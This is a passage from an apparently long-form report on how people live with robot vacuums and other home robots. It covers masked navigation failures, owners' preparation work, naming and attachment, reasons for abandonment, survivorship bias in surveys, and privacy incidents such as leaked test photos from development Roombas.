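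The navigation results were mixed too. Even the slowest of the mapping robots finished three times faster, on average, than the robots that moved at random. But two of the camera-guided models failed in half of their runs to reach a gap between the sofa, a wall and a bin, and the random robots covered the floor more dependably. An owner who watched them would probably have preferred the faster, more orderly machines and might not have noticed the missed gap, since people don't often look behind the sofa.

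These tests could not show how the robots would manage in an ordinary home. Vaussard and colleagues point out that their flat was static, while a house changes all the time, so the robustness of the navigation remained untested. Their flat was in effect a prepared home, where nobody left a sock on the floor or moved a chair halfway through a run. In the invented example, such a test would measure the fragile robot's 95% but miss its 50%. Repeating the test with a fixed set of cables, clothes and toys on the floor would show the difference.

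### Less work, or different work?

Masked failures can affect what people believe a machine can do. A related argument, which long predates robot vacuums, concerns how much work machines save. In *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household technology in the United States repeatedly changed housework without reducing it for the women who did most of it. *More work for Roomba?* (Coggins, 2022) applies this argument to domestic robots.

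Coggins's main example from Cowan is the cast-iron stove. Before it became common in the mid-19th century, a typical dinner was a stew in a single pot, which could boil on the open hearth with an occasional stir. Men gathered and chopped the wood and kept the fire going. The stove had an oven and several hobs, so a cook could bake, roast and boil at the same time, but she had to stay beside it and control the heat. Men no longer had to supply the wood, so their share of the work shrank. Families got used to better food, with cakes and meals of several dishes, and women spent more time in the kitchen to provide it.

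Coggins also cites Joan Vanek's finding that the time American women spent on housework stayed roughly the same between 1924 and 1974. Washing machines made each load easier, but people washed clothes more often.

Coggins doubts that robot vacuums save any time, because owners have to clear space for them, rescue them and do extra vacuuming. In Atlanta, a robot also raised one mother's expectations. She said it kept her floors so clean that she did a major clean of the rest of the house to match. Coggins presents the evidence on the Roomba as solid, and the account of what may happen with children's robots and companion robots as more conceptual.

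The evidence that Roomba owners often spend as long cleaning as before is limited. It comes from the 2007 interviews with 30 enthusiasts, who fussed over their machines more than most people would, and nobody timed their cleaning. The later British study by Vrain and colleagues found a large drop in people's own cleaning time. *Why Automate This?* (2025), a study of which chores people want robots to do, also cites research showing that robot vacuums reduce cleaning time. The machines seem to remove some of the work and shift some of it to other tasks. How much they remove depends on the home, and the person who no longer has to vacuum may not be the one who now picks things up.

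Preparation is easy to leave out of such sums and out of the machine's record. For *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five caregivers and analysed social-media posts. In their account, a voice assistant could appear responsive because a parent had rephrased the child's request in words it would recognise. They warn that "invisible human compensation" may sustain a system's apparent intelligence, and argue that evaluations should count this labour as part of how the system performs. They did not measure how much of this work caregivers did. For the fragile vacuum, their proposal would mean reporting, for example, that it finished 95% of runs with five minutes of tidying and 50% without.

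People do similar work around robots outside the home. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes delivery robots that appeared to cross the streets alone while human operators quietly followed them, and calls this "staged autonomy". The company that employs such operators knows they are there, but passers-by may not. With a robot vacuum, the owner does the work and usually knows it, while the manufacturer may not see it at all.

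Some reply to Coggins that people have always adapted to useful machines and that the bargain is often a good one. Coggins largely accepts this, and says the extra work can be worthwhile if households enjoy what the robots help them produce. Some do. One of the 2007 enthusiasts praised the Roomba for "kind of forcing us to be neater people". Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, a report on Jodi Forlizzi's research, mentions owners who decided that a vacuum able to clean under the furniture was worth keeping clutter off the floor for. A woman in Turkey was ready to replace decorative rugs she liked because they got in the way of the robot, which she called the best household item she had bought. Another owner there knew which furniture would suit the robot but refused to change the decor for it.

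These people could weigh the costs because they had already lived with a robot. An owner's pleasure in a tidy floor doesn't show how the machine would perform on an untidy one, and a buyer needs to know that before choosing a model. Zengin suggests that manufacturers supply guides on how to prepare a home, so that owners don't have to learn everything after the purchase. The household that broke out its bathroom threshold learned only afterwards that ramps for robot vacuums were sold online.

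## Do owners who name the machine supervise it differently?

Some owners name their robot and talk to it, and they may look after it better or put up with more from it. The home studies offer some support for this, but none tested whether the name itself makes a difference. Owners also differ in how they explain failures. One may say that the robot's sensors need cleaning, while another says that it is being stubborn.

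### How many owners name their robot?

| Owners | Named their robot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roomba enthusiasts, 2007 | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Atlanta households after two weeks, 2010 | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| Robot-vacuum owners in four countries, 2025 | about 870 of 2,000 | 43% |
| Online survey of Roomba owners, 2008 | 87 of 379 | 23% |
| Pittsburgh households, 2006 | 2 of 14 | 14% |
| Swiss households, 2013 | 1 of 9 | 11% |

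Much of the variation in naming rates comes from how researchers found the owners. Sung and colleagues chose devoted owners for their 2007 study, so a high rate is unsurprising. The lowest rates come from very small samples. If 23% of households named their robots, about a third of groups of nine households would contain one named robot or none. The single name that Fink and colleagues recorded in Switzerland is therefore compatible with the 2008 survey.

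In Atlanta, Sung and colleagues saw only six new names after the first two weeks. As many as 19 households may have named their robot in total, or fewer if some of the six names replaced earlier ones. One enthusiast's household changed its Roomba's name from Robocop to Aarnold because they thought the new name suited its personality better. The researchers may have prompted some of the later names, since naming was on the checklist they gave people at two weeks.

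Some enthusiasts named their robots for practical reasons, either to tell them apart or because the family talked about them so often. In the 2008 survey by Sung and colleagues, 34 of the 71 people with more than one Roomba had named them (48%), compared with 53 of the other 308 (17%). But people with several robots were probably also keener on them. A third of these owners said they had got another because they loved the first.

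Marsh McLennan's *Binary hearts* (2025) surveyed about 4,200 owners of household robots online in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Among owners of robot mowers, 58% had named theirs. Across all types of robot, the rate ranged from 36% in one country to 73% in another, so a single figure for all owners means little. BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant* reports that over 80% of Roombas have names. That figure might include labels such as "Upstairs", which people type in when an app asks what to call the machine.

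### How random movement becomes a personality

Most of the enthusiasts traced their Roomba's personality to its random movement. It did not repeat itself the way they expected a machine to, so it reminded them of a person. They also treated its faults, such as getting stuck on a particular piece of furniture or bumping into the same wall, as part of its character. One man with two Roombas called the first "more crazy" because it ran into things and went where it shouldn't. He described the second as knowing what it was doing, although he knew that both ran much the same software.

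People in the 2008 survey called their Roombas stubborn, temperamental or flirty, and one owner compared theirs to a "naughty two year old". Some thought their Roomba favoured a particular spot in the home.

A robot can get stuck in the same place more than once by chance alone. Suppose a home has ten places that are equally likely to trap it. After five rescues, the chance that at least two were in the same place is 1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / 10⁵, or about 70%. An owner could easily conclude that the robot dislikes that place. Three or more rescues in one place would happen by chance in only about 9% of such homes, so at that point it is worth checking the place for a cause.

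People name other possessions too. *A car called Keith*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who asked people why they had named their possessions, describes many names inspired by bad or unexpected behaviour, including a pen called Loki because it was fickle. It suggests that people try to make sense of an object that behaves strangely by comparing it with other people. If so, an unreliable robot may be more likely to get a name, and an owner whose tolerance seems to come from the name may have chosen it because the robot kept going wrong.

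The risk for oversight is that owners attribute a fault to the robot's character instead of diagnosing it. Enthusiasts talked about the "Circle Dance", in which a Roomba circles on one spot. This happens when dust clogs the sensors, and cleaning them fixes it. An owner who thinks the robot is just a bit crazy has no reason to check the sensors.

But people who talk about a robot as if it had feelings or a personality can still find the cause of a problem. The enthusiasts cleaned their Roombas often to prevent the Circle Dance. The woman who threw out her shag rug said the robot kept "getting frustrated" with the long pile. She had correctly identified what was stopping it and could do something about it. "Stubborn" is less helpful because it attributes the problem to the robot's nature, which the owner can't change. None of the Roomba studies checked whether people who used such words missed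 more faults than others.

Random movement can't fully explain why owners see a personality in their vacuums, since many newer models clean in orderly strips. In the 2025 survey, 32% of robot-vacuum owners agreed that theirs had its own personality, while 12% of the people surveyed in 2008 said they had given their Roomba one. Agreeing with a statement is easier than reporting something one has done, so the figures don't show an increase, but they suggest that the habit has persisted as the technology changed. It also varies among owners, since 18% of pet owners in 2008 saw a personality in their Roomba, compared with 6% of people without pets.

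### Are owners who name their robots happier with them?

In the 2008 survey, owners who had named their Roomba rated their satisfaction at 4.99 out of 7, compared with 4.57 for those who had not. The difference is statistically significant but small. If one owner were picked at random from each group, the one who had named the robot would be more satisfied about 58 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Satisfaction varied much more with how often owners still vacuumed by hand.

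Sung and colleagues say their survey can't show whether naming the robot made owners more satisfied or being satisfied led them to name it. There is good reason to suspect the second. Of the owners who said when they had chosen the name, 83% chose it after getting the robot, so they had a chance to see it work first. Some of the 2007 enthusiasts said their Roomba "deserved" a name because of all it did for them.

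The name and the high rating could also share another cause. A person who loves their first Roomba may buy a second and then need names to tell them apart. Having children could also be a cause, since households with children rated their satisfaction at 4.93, against 4.53 for the others, a gap almost as large as the one for naming. If children also like to name robots, some of the apparent effect of naming would actually come from having children.

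### Does affection lead to better care?

In Atlanta, households that still treated the robot as a social being and responded to it emotionally tended to put more effort into maintaining it. Sung and colleagues give no figures for this. Again, the attachment could be a cause of the maintenance or a result of it, because a robot with clean brushes keeps working and is easier to stay fond of.

The enthusiasts give the clearest account of affection leading owners to do work for the robot. When Sung and colleagues asked whether picking things up off the floor was a burden, people described it as a token of appreciation for the robot's hard work, and some said it was the least they could do. They were explaining their own behaviour and were more attached to their robots than most owners, but it is plausible that a person who feels this way will clear the floor more reliably.

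Some things owners did out of affection were not useful supervision. One man scolded his Roomba and his mopping robot when they nearly collided in the kitchen, though only moving one of them would have made a difference. He was surprised that he had treated them as if they could understand him.

Affection can also make people keep a machine that they ought to replace. One household was very reluctant to exchange its Roomba, called Spot, even though it needed exchanging. Another enthusiast bought one of the first Roombas, which soon failed because of technical problems, and kept buying replacements. In the 2025 survey, 74% of owners with a strong emotional bond said they would pay to repair their robot rather than replace it, compared with 16% of those with a weak bond. These are stated intentions, and the robot's quality may explain some of the difference, since a good robot is both easier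 to love and more worth repairing. Marsh McLennan presents the bond as a commercial opportunity for manufacturers, but an owner who is loyal to a poor machine may put up with its failures for longer.

### Elvis, and a robot without a name

Fink and colleagues concluded from their Swiss study that researchers had overestimated the social side of owning a robot vacuum. Only one robot was given a name, Elvis, apparently for fun. Few people treated the robot socially, and most of those who did soon stopped and came to see it as just another cleaning tool. The Atlanta households showed a similar but smaller change, with 19 of the 30 talking to their Roomba in the first two weeks and 12 doing so by the sixth month.

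Apart from children, the exception in Switzerland was the 71-year-old woman with the Persian carpets. She never named her robot, but she talked to it, compared it to her dog and said she felt attached to it. At first she collected dust alongside it because she would have felt bad leaving it to work alone. She also moved her piles of magazines out of pity for it. Before going on holiday, she phoned the researchers, worried that the robot would lack attention, and asked if she should lend it to a neighbour.

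Her affection led her to tidy up and to help the robot when it got tangled in the carpet, but she did not become a regular user. Fink and colleagues list her as an occasional user and write elsewhere in the article that she stopped using it completely after about three months.

A name is a poor measure of attachment. One of the 2007 enthusiasts had not named her Roomba but called it her "BABY". In the 2008 survey, people who had named their robot were no more likely than others to think it had a personality. But one woman in Live Science's report on Jodi Forlizzi's research said she called her Roomba Manuel because it had a personality and was doing a person's work.

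### Experiments with names and errors

Experimenters can avoid the problem of who chooses to name a robot by assigning names at random. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) had 51 people solve a puzzle with an industrial robot arm. The arm pointed to which disk to move and where to put it, and participants checked each move against a printed solution. Half of them read that the robot was a colleague called Paul, and the other half read that it was a tool with the model name PR-5. After several rounds without a fault, the arm pointed to a wrong position and participants had to press an emergency button.

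Average trust fell from 85 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the name made no significant difference to the fall. But people who had worked with Paul felt they understood the robot's workings better, rating its transparency at 3.02 out of 4 compared with 2.59 for PR-5, even though the two worked in exactly the same way. Roesler warns that describing a robot in human terms may give people a false sense of understanding, a risk that also applies when owners call a vacuum "stubborn".

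The experiment was smaller than planned, and people rated Paul no more human than PR-5, so it can't rule out a modest effect on trust. It also can't show whether a name makes people slower to step in, because everyone had instructions to press the button.

In a more recent paper, *‘Say My Name’*, Mookherjee, El Halabi and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on humanoid robots in hospitality. After a robot failed to provide a service properly, people were more willing to buy from the business again if the robot had a name, mainly when it had little control over what went wrong. They also saw the named robot as warmer. It is fair to forgive a robot for a mistake it could not prevent, but an owner who forgives a vacuum for getting stuck under the sofa still has to lift the sofa to free it.

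Who chooses the name also seems to matter. Stoner, Loken and Stadler Blank (2018), in *The Name Game*, found in three studies that people valued a product more after naming it themselves, because a fitting or creative name made it feel more like their own. *Investigating the Effects of Intelligent Products on Psychological Ownership* (2025), a doctoral thesis on autonomous products, reports that people were more willing to buy one when they could name it than when the company named it. Both are better evidence about buying than about supervision, but they make it plausible that naming a robot raises satisfaction a little, even if satisfied owners are also more likely to name one.

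Blame may depend more on how independent the robot seems. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human partner if they thought it was autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings if they thought it was not. The paper also cites research in which people held partners with less apparent agency *more* responsible, so the question is unsettled. If the first result holds at home, owners who think their vacuum is autonomous may blame it for sucking up a sock and overlook the person who left the sock there.

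People can also tolerate a robot's failures when it has no name. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants accepted failures along the way as long as the robot eventually finished the task. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot that apologised for its errors with facial expressions and sounds. People felt better about the interaction afterwards, but the apology only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. The share of participants willing to let it try again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

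These results transfer to homes only in part. An owner's trust will probably fall after an error whatever the robot is called, and fall further if errors continue. The size of any benefit from a name is much less certain. Roesler's participants spent about 35 minutes with a robot that somebody else had named, and saw it fail once. An owner has paid for the machine, may see it fail dozens of times over several months, and has no printed solution to check its work against.

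Researchers could test this by inviting a random half of new owners to name their robot and following both groups for six months. They would need about 175 households in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction as small as the one in the 2008 survey. That is nearly 12 times as many households in total as in the Atlanta study. They would also have to record rescues, early stops and brush cleaning, since people might like a named robot more without looking after it any better.

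## Why do owners stop using the machine?

By the end of Fink and colleagues' six-month study, three of the nine Swiss households had made the Roomba part of their cleaning routine, four used it now and then, and two had stopped using it.

The number of occasional users is a little uncertain. One of those four families moved abroad after five months and missed the last visit, and the 71-year-old woman had apparently stopped using the machine by then. If we count her among those who stopped and leave out the family that moved, there were three adopters, two occasional users and three households that had stopped.

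It makes sense that the occasional users wanted to keep a robot they would not have bought. A buyer has to decide whether a robot is worth about $400, the average price given in *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?* (Bauwens and Fink, 2012), while an owner only needs to find room for it. One participant doubted that the Roomba was worth that much and said with Miele, a German appliance brand, "you know what you get".

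Bauwens and Fink, writing about the same nine households, report that the three groups were already recognisable two weeks after the robot arrived and did not change afterwards. First impressions seem to have mattered a great deal, though one household in Atlanta stopped using its robot only after five months. Sung and colleagues do not say how many of their 30 Atlanta households stopped, so their larger study can't confirm the proportions in the Swiss study.

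### High hopes

People in the two households that later stopped using the robot had given it the highest overall rating of any group, 5.7 out of 7, before they saw it. People in the three households that later adopted it had given it the lowest, 4.5. Fink and colleagues suggest that the robot disappointed people who had expected a lot and pleasantly surprised those who had expected less.

The later ratings fit this explanation. People filled in the questionnaire five times, and the average over the whole study was 6.2 for adopters and 3.8 for households that stopped. Without the first rating, the averages are about 6.6 and 3.3. Living with the robot must have changed people's minds, because the two groups' scores crossed over and moved well apart after the first rating. Unusually high or low scores often drift back towards the middle when people answer again, but that drift alone would not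 explain this change.

The evidence for the gap at the start is weaker. The analysis included only 15 people's ratings, so the 5.7 comes from a handful of people, and Fink and colleagues report no separate test of the first ratings. One of the two households that stopped also fits the explanation poorly, because the father had a background in robotics and more realistic expectations than the other participants.

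Many of the hopes were beyond what any robot vacuum of the time could do. The Swiss participants generally expected the robot to clean better than their ordinary vacuum, and in less time. In Atlanta, six people who had never heard of robot vacuums relied on films and fiction, and expected features such as detecting dirt from a distance.

Bauwens and Fink recommend telling buyers how long a robot normally takes to clean a given area. One of their participants suggested that shops let people try a robot for a few days. That would be long enough to show whether it can get over the door sills, but too short to show whether it keeps breaking down.

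### Too much work for the result

The Atlanta man had said beforehand that having to pick up clutter first would put him off, and he stopped using the machine for that reason, so he was not disappointed in this way.

A single man in Switzerland, by contrast, spent a Sunday afternoon fixing his Wi-Fi access point to the living-room wall so the robot would not get tangled in the cables, and rearranged all the furniture in the room. He then stopped using his ordinary vacuum altogether. The other two households that adopted a robot also had less cleaning to do. One mother no longer swept under the kitchen table three times a day, and another cut her vacuuming from three or four times a week to once.

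According to Bauwens and Fink, none of the other six households had made comparable changes. People put more effort into a machine that is already saving them work, and some of these households had less work to save, so they would not necessarily have succeeded by trying harder. Someone who vacuums for 25 minutes every two weeks would save no time by running a robot three times a week if each run took five minutes of preparation, because the preparation would take 30 minutes over the same two weeks.

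Some people also saw no reason to change how they lived and give up things they enjoyed for a vacuum cleaner. One participant kept piles of books and her own sculptures on the floor. Others liked to eat in the living room and left trays on the floor, some with marmalade on them.

### Cleaning standards

One Swiss woman believed that nobody could clean as efficiently and properly as she did. She accepted no help from her husband, a cleaning service or the robot, so a better robot might have made no difference to her.

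High standards do not generally rule out a robot, though. Of the two Swiss households that vacuumed more or less daily, one adopted the robot and the other stopped using it. The two that hardly ever vacuumed split the same way.

The daily cleaners who gave up on the robot were a couple with a toddler. They first ran it downstairs at night, when their son couldn't play with it, but the noise woke them. Then they switched it on before going for a walk or out into the garden. This addressed both problems, but they still stopped using it. Their home also had a door sill that the robot couldn't cross.

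A member of one household that stopped using its robot told Bauwens and Fink, "I clean faster and better than Roomba", and said that using it lost them time. They probably did clean faster and better. But whether the robot lost them time depends on what they did while it ran, because even a slow robot takes little of an owner's time if the owner is out.

### Breakdowns

Another Atlanta household liked how well the Roomba cleaned but stopped using it after five months because it kept breaking down. Sung and colleagues explain that people expected a costly robot to be reliable and compared it with the vacuum cleaner it was replacing, which in some homes had lasted more than ten years.

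Frequent use makes a robot vacuum seem less reliable than an ordinary one, even if both fail at the same rate per use. Suppose each fails once in 50 uses. An ordinary vacuum used once a week fails about once a year, while a robot used every day fails about every seven weeks.

Poor maintenance caused many of the errors in Atlanta, so cleaning the brushes more often might have helped. Sung and colleagues do not say what went wrong in this home, however. A study that ended after three months would have counted the household as a success.

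### Forgotten machines and busy owners

Some people stop using their robot without ever deciding to. Sung and colleagues describe Atlanta owners who hid theirs behind a sofa or in a spare room and forgot about it, but do not follow any of these households individually. A mother in Switzerland, whose family used their robot only occasionally, also disliked having it on show. She did not want a vacuum cleaner next to the dining table when friends came for dinner, because it "looks too much like work".

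Owners may also hide the robot because they have already lost interest in it and see little reason to keep it in the living room. Researchers could test how much storage affects use by asking half of a group of new owners to keep their robot in plain view and comparing how often each half uses it.

Owners sometimes stop using a machine for reasons that have little to do with the machine. *Co-STAR* (2026), a one-week trial of a robot that leads mental exercises for people with dementia, describes a participant, Georgia, who was keen to use the robot and had no technical trouble but completed only one session, of about 65 minutes. Her grandchildren were visiting, she had recently moved, and some of her belongings were still at her old home. She had thought she could keep the robot for a month, and asked to have it again once the children were back at school. In a one-week trial, postponing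 use in this way looks like losing interest.

### Larger studies of other devices

The Roomba studies are too small to show which causes are most common. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked people why they refused or abandoned them. They conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to start using it, and useful for them to continue. The robot was Karotz, a 30-centimetre electronic rabbit that read out news, weather forecasts and reminders. A phone can do most of this, so the robot was easy to give up. The Atlanta household with the unreliable Roomba shows that usefulness is not always enough.

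*Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices* (Koehler, Lazar and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 17 people at a technology company each chose up to $1,000 worth of devices to help with a personal goal. Within two months they had abandoned almost 80% of the 35 devices bought with the study's money. The main reasons they gave were that the devices were meant for a different sort of person, the data was not useful, or upkeep was too much work. The participants were better than most people at fixing technical problems, but they had not spent their own money, and most of the devices were wearables, which people have to remember to charge and put on.

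Household devices seem to stay in use longer. *An Exploratory Study for Understanding Reasons of (Not-)Using Internet of Things* (Garg and Kim, 2018) surveyed 489 people in the United States who had chosen to use a connected device, including some who had since stopped.

| Type of use | Stopped | Still using | Share who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and wellbeing, such as activity trackers | 108 | 254 | 30% |
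| Logging personal data | 85 | 213 | 29% |
| Security, such as cameras and locks | 17 | 59 | 22% |
| Home automation, such as thermostats and voice assistants | 12 | 45 | 21% |
| Connected home, such as doorbells and smoke alarms | 16 | 82 | 16% |

The figure for home automation covers only 57 people, so the true share could be anywhere between about an eighth and a third. It is still plausible that the share is lower than for trackers. Several people told Garg and Kim that using devices such as thermostats and locks became a habit more easily than using something they had to wear, and one said that a device worked by default once installed.

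The most common reason for stopping was a problem with the device itself, such as too many features (72 responses), followed by the time, effort or money it took to maintain (57). Lost motivation came up in 43 responses, and too much or incorrect information in 34. Privacy came up in 32, but always together with another reason. Most responses were about trackers, so the order could be quite different for vacuums or thermostats. One person stopped because the device cost more to maintain than it saved, which could also be a reason to stop using a vacuum or thermostat.

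A low rate of abandonment does not prove that owners are satisfied. An owner can stop wearing an activity tracker, but a heated house needs some kind of thermostat. Someone who dislikes a learning thermostat may therefore turn off its automatic features instead of removing it, as the man in Arizona did with Auto-Away, and still count as a user in a survey.

Researchers who measure use by how often people open the app could make the opposite mistake and count a purifier that works perfectly as abandoned. *How Do People Adapt to Use of an IoT Air Purifier?* (Cho, Lee and Lee, 2019) describes four stages of living with a connected air purifier, from low expectations to minimal use, and reports that automation helped bring about the last stage. A purifier that switches itself on when the air is dirty needs little attention from its owner.

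### Keeping a machine without using it

Eighteen of the 19 families that Zhao and McEwen revisited in 2025 still had the reading robot they had hosted four years earlier. The children were between seven and ten, too old for lessons meant for preschoolers. Some families still charged the robot and used it to play music, while others kept it as a memento. Zhao and McEwen also cite a study by Bentley and colleagues in which families kept smart speakers without using all their features, because they expected to find them useful later. Asking people whether they still have a device is therefore a poor way to find out whether they use it.

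Owners also sometimes stop using a device because it has done its job, as the reading robot had. Koehler and colleagues suggest designing some smart devices for short-term use. Robot vacuums and mowers rarely become unnecessary in this way, because floors keep getting dirty and grass keeps growing. If one sits unused, somebody has usually gone back to doing the work by hand.

### Who is left to ask?

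Surveys of current owners, such as the one in 2008, flatter a machine because they miss people who have given up. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. The Swiss ratings give an idea of its size. If each household counts equally, the average overall rating is

(3 × 6.2 + 4 × 4.5 + 2 × 3.8) / 9 ≈ 4.9

Without the two households that stopped, it rises to 5.2. A survey of the three adopting households alone would give 6.2.

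The same bias can distort a study that follows people over time. In *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk report interviews with 21 people before the Karotz robot arrived, 18 after two weeks, 13 after two months and seven after six months. They note that the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits after those who had rejected it dropped out.

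Remarks about emotional attachment rose from 2% of the experiences people described at two months to 8% at six. Part of the rise could have come from people leaving. If the seven who stayed had made all the attachment remarks at two months, those remarks would have been about 4% of what the seven said then. The rest of the rise was probably a real change, though this is based on about 16 remarks.

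*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), by the same team, reports that people's opinions of the robot fell at first and rose later. The paper attributes the rise to familiarity, since people tend to like things more as they get used to them. The average rating could also rise because unhappy owners left. If five owners rate a robot at 6 and five rate it at 3, the average is 4.5. If three of the unhappy owners then leave, the average rises to 5.1, even though nobody has changed their rating.

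Average ratings of a robot can rise because people who stop using it are no longer questioned. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the same people throughout or keep questioning those who have stopped. Fink and colleagues kept visiting the households that had given up, and the average overall rating in their study fell from 5.2 to 4.5. Their robot was very different from Karotz, so this does not prove that departures caused the rise in Karotz's ratings.

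Online reviews also miss many failures because people often write them soon after buying the machine. The Atlanta household with the unreliable Roomba could truthfully have praised its cleaning in the first month. Angry buyers also write reviews, which lowers the average rating, but someone who has forgotten about their robot is unlikely to write one.

*Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* compares people who kept a companion robot after four months with people who returned it, which is one good way to study why owners stop. Many recent home studies are too short to show whether anyone stops permanently. For example, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ELLA*, tested a storytelling robot with ten children for eight days. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) lasted long enough, but five people are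 too few to show how common abandonment is.

For newer vacuums, the best evidence is still the British study by Vrain and colleagues. The households' cleaning times suggest that most were still running their robots a year after the trial. That is a larger share than in Switzerland, but the samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

### Giving up as a veto

Giving up the machine is also a form of oversight, and the most reliable one owners have. A no-go zone works only if the map is right, and someone else in the house can change a thermostat setting back. A robot vacuum that is put away with a flat battery can't break another mirror. Owners need no app, account or technical skill to stop using a machine, and they don't have to know what is wrong with it. The Loughborough couple who kept undoing each other's settings ended the problem by giving up the whole system.

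Owners who stop using the machine also lose what it did well. The household in Atlanta got rid of the breakdowns but lost the cleaning it liked. Somebody who can't push an ordinary vacuum may have to depend on another person again if they stop, so they may put up with a bad machine for longer.

The manufacturer learns very little from an owner who stops. If the machine has no internet connection, the company has only a record of the sale. If a vacuum is connected, the company may notice that the runs have ended, but the cause could be clutter, repeated faults, a visit from the grandchildren or a robot forgotten in a spare room. Each cause needs a different response. Better obstacle detection might have persuaded the man who hated picking things up to keep using his machine, and a reminder might have helped the people who forgot, but neither would have changed the mind of the woman who wanted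 to do all the cleaning herself.

The record of earlier runs can help explain why some owners stopped using the machine. A series of error messages before the last run suggests that the owner got tired of faults. But an owner who got tired of tidying the floor for the machine may leave a record of successful runs, because the tidying prevented errors. The record may then show neither the owner's reason for stopping nor the machine's difficulty with untidy floors.

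Asking people why they stopped using a machine works only if they answer. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, four of the 14 enrolled families left before they were due to take the robot home, and only one explained why, saying they felt no need for extra help. When a robot that used to run regularly has been idle for a month, a manufacturer could send a short question through the app, with a few reasons to choose from, though owners who have deleted the app wouldn't see it.

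## What happens out of the owner's sight, and who answers for it?

A manufacturer can see in its records that a connected vacuum has stopped running, but the owner can't see what data the manufacturer receives. Owners in the Roomba studies learned to spot problems that were in the room with them, such as tangled brushes and missed crumbs. They can't spot a map or photograph leaving the house over Wi-Fi in the same way, because the robot cleans no differently when it sends one. Other harm happens in the garden at night, when the mower is running and everyone is asleep.

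### What a connected vacuum can collect

The Roombas in the early studies had no camera or internet connection, but many current vacuums have both. Mozilla's *Ecovacs Deebot* (2021), a privacy review by the foundation behind the Firefox browser, mentions cameras, microphones and laser mapping sensors on vacuums from the Chinese manufacturer Ecovacs. The software also produces a map of the home and a log of the robot's runs. Many Atlanta owners started their robots as they left in the morning, so a few months of logged start times from such a household would show when the home is usually empty.

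How much of this data leaves the house depends on the model and its settings. A vacuum can use its camera to steer around a shoe without sending the picture anywhere. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the Chinese drone maker DJI stores some sensor data from its Romo vacuum on company servers. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* announces a "Local Data Mode" in which the robot will not upload video or map data, so without that mode it presumably uploads at least some.

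An owner can't tell what a robot is sending by watching it. Notebookcheck describes a demonstration in which a journalist, Julian Fell, and a security researcher, Dennis Giese, looked through the camera of an Ecovacs vacuum with its owner's agreement. Giese was in Berlin, thousands of miles away, and the vacuum apparently made no warning sound when the camera came on. A skilled owner could monitor the home network instead, but encryption normally hides the content. The owner would learn how much data the robot sends and to which server, but not whether the data was a map or a video of the kitchen.

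### Photographs from test homes

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 took pictures of a woman on the toilet and a young child, and the pictures later turned up in private online groups, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). The reporter Eileen Guo told Marketplace that the pictures went from test users' homes to iRobot's servers, and then to contractors such as Scale AI, which hires people to label images so that software can learn to recognise obstacles. Workers in Venezuela then shared at least 15 of them on social media.

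Nobody in the homes could have seen this happen. The pictures came to light because somebody passed the screenshots to Guo's magazine, MIT Technology Review, which published the story in December 2022. Its follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), reports that the testers had signed agreements and knew about the camera. One recalled a prominent sticker on the robot about video recording. The agreements they shared with the magazine mentioned machine learning, but not that people would look at the pictures. iRobot replied that tests involving image labelling had their own specific terms.

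Nearly a dozen testers contacted the magazine because the story concerned them, so their views may not be typical of all testers. One had assumed that staff would watch the video only if something went wrong. Another, Greg, expected software to do most of the work and people to handle the exceptions. A third thought that any labelling would stay inside the company. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that the videos would be labelled, but stressed that he was not an average internet user. These testers were probably better informed than most owners, and what they knew came more from their own backgrounds than from anything iRobot had told them.

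The company's agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot operated. This pre-cleaning for privacy is harder than picking up cables because mistakes are harder to notice. A household finds out the same day if the robot gets stuck on a cable, but the robot photographs an overlooked child and finishes its run as usual. The privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn also objects that one person's signature counted as consent for everyone in the home.

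iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine got in touch, and said it had notified the people in the 15 images. The testers who came forward had heard nothing. iRobot also pointed out that the pictures came from paid testers and employees, so the case does not show that customers' pictures leaked.

The leak does show why a good security rating for the machine is not enough. According to Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas*, the foundation had put Roombas on its list of best products year after year, and a security firm it hired in 2022 found no problems with a Roomba i3. But the firm was testing the vacuum cleaner, and the pictures had leaked through a contractor's staff.

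### Do owners change the settings?

The clearest figures on this come from smart speakers and are several years old. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners and found that almost half did not know that the company stored their recordings permanently and that they could listen to them. Only about a quarter had reviewed any recordings, and very few had deleted one. Vacuum owners may well know less, since a speaker's replies remind people that it is listening, and a vacuum cleaning the floor gives no similar reminder.

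DJI's app lets Romo owners delete their footage or have it cleared automatically every 14 days. That helps only owners who know there is footage, and even they can't confirm from the screen that it has gone. heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* mentions allegations that Ecovacs kept recordings its users had deleted and used them to train its AI.

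### An intruder who made a noise

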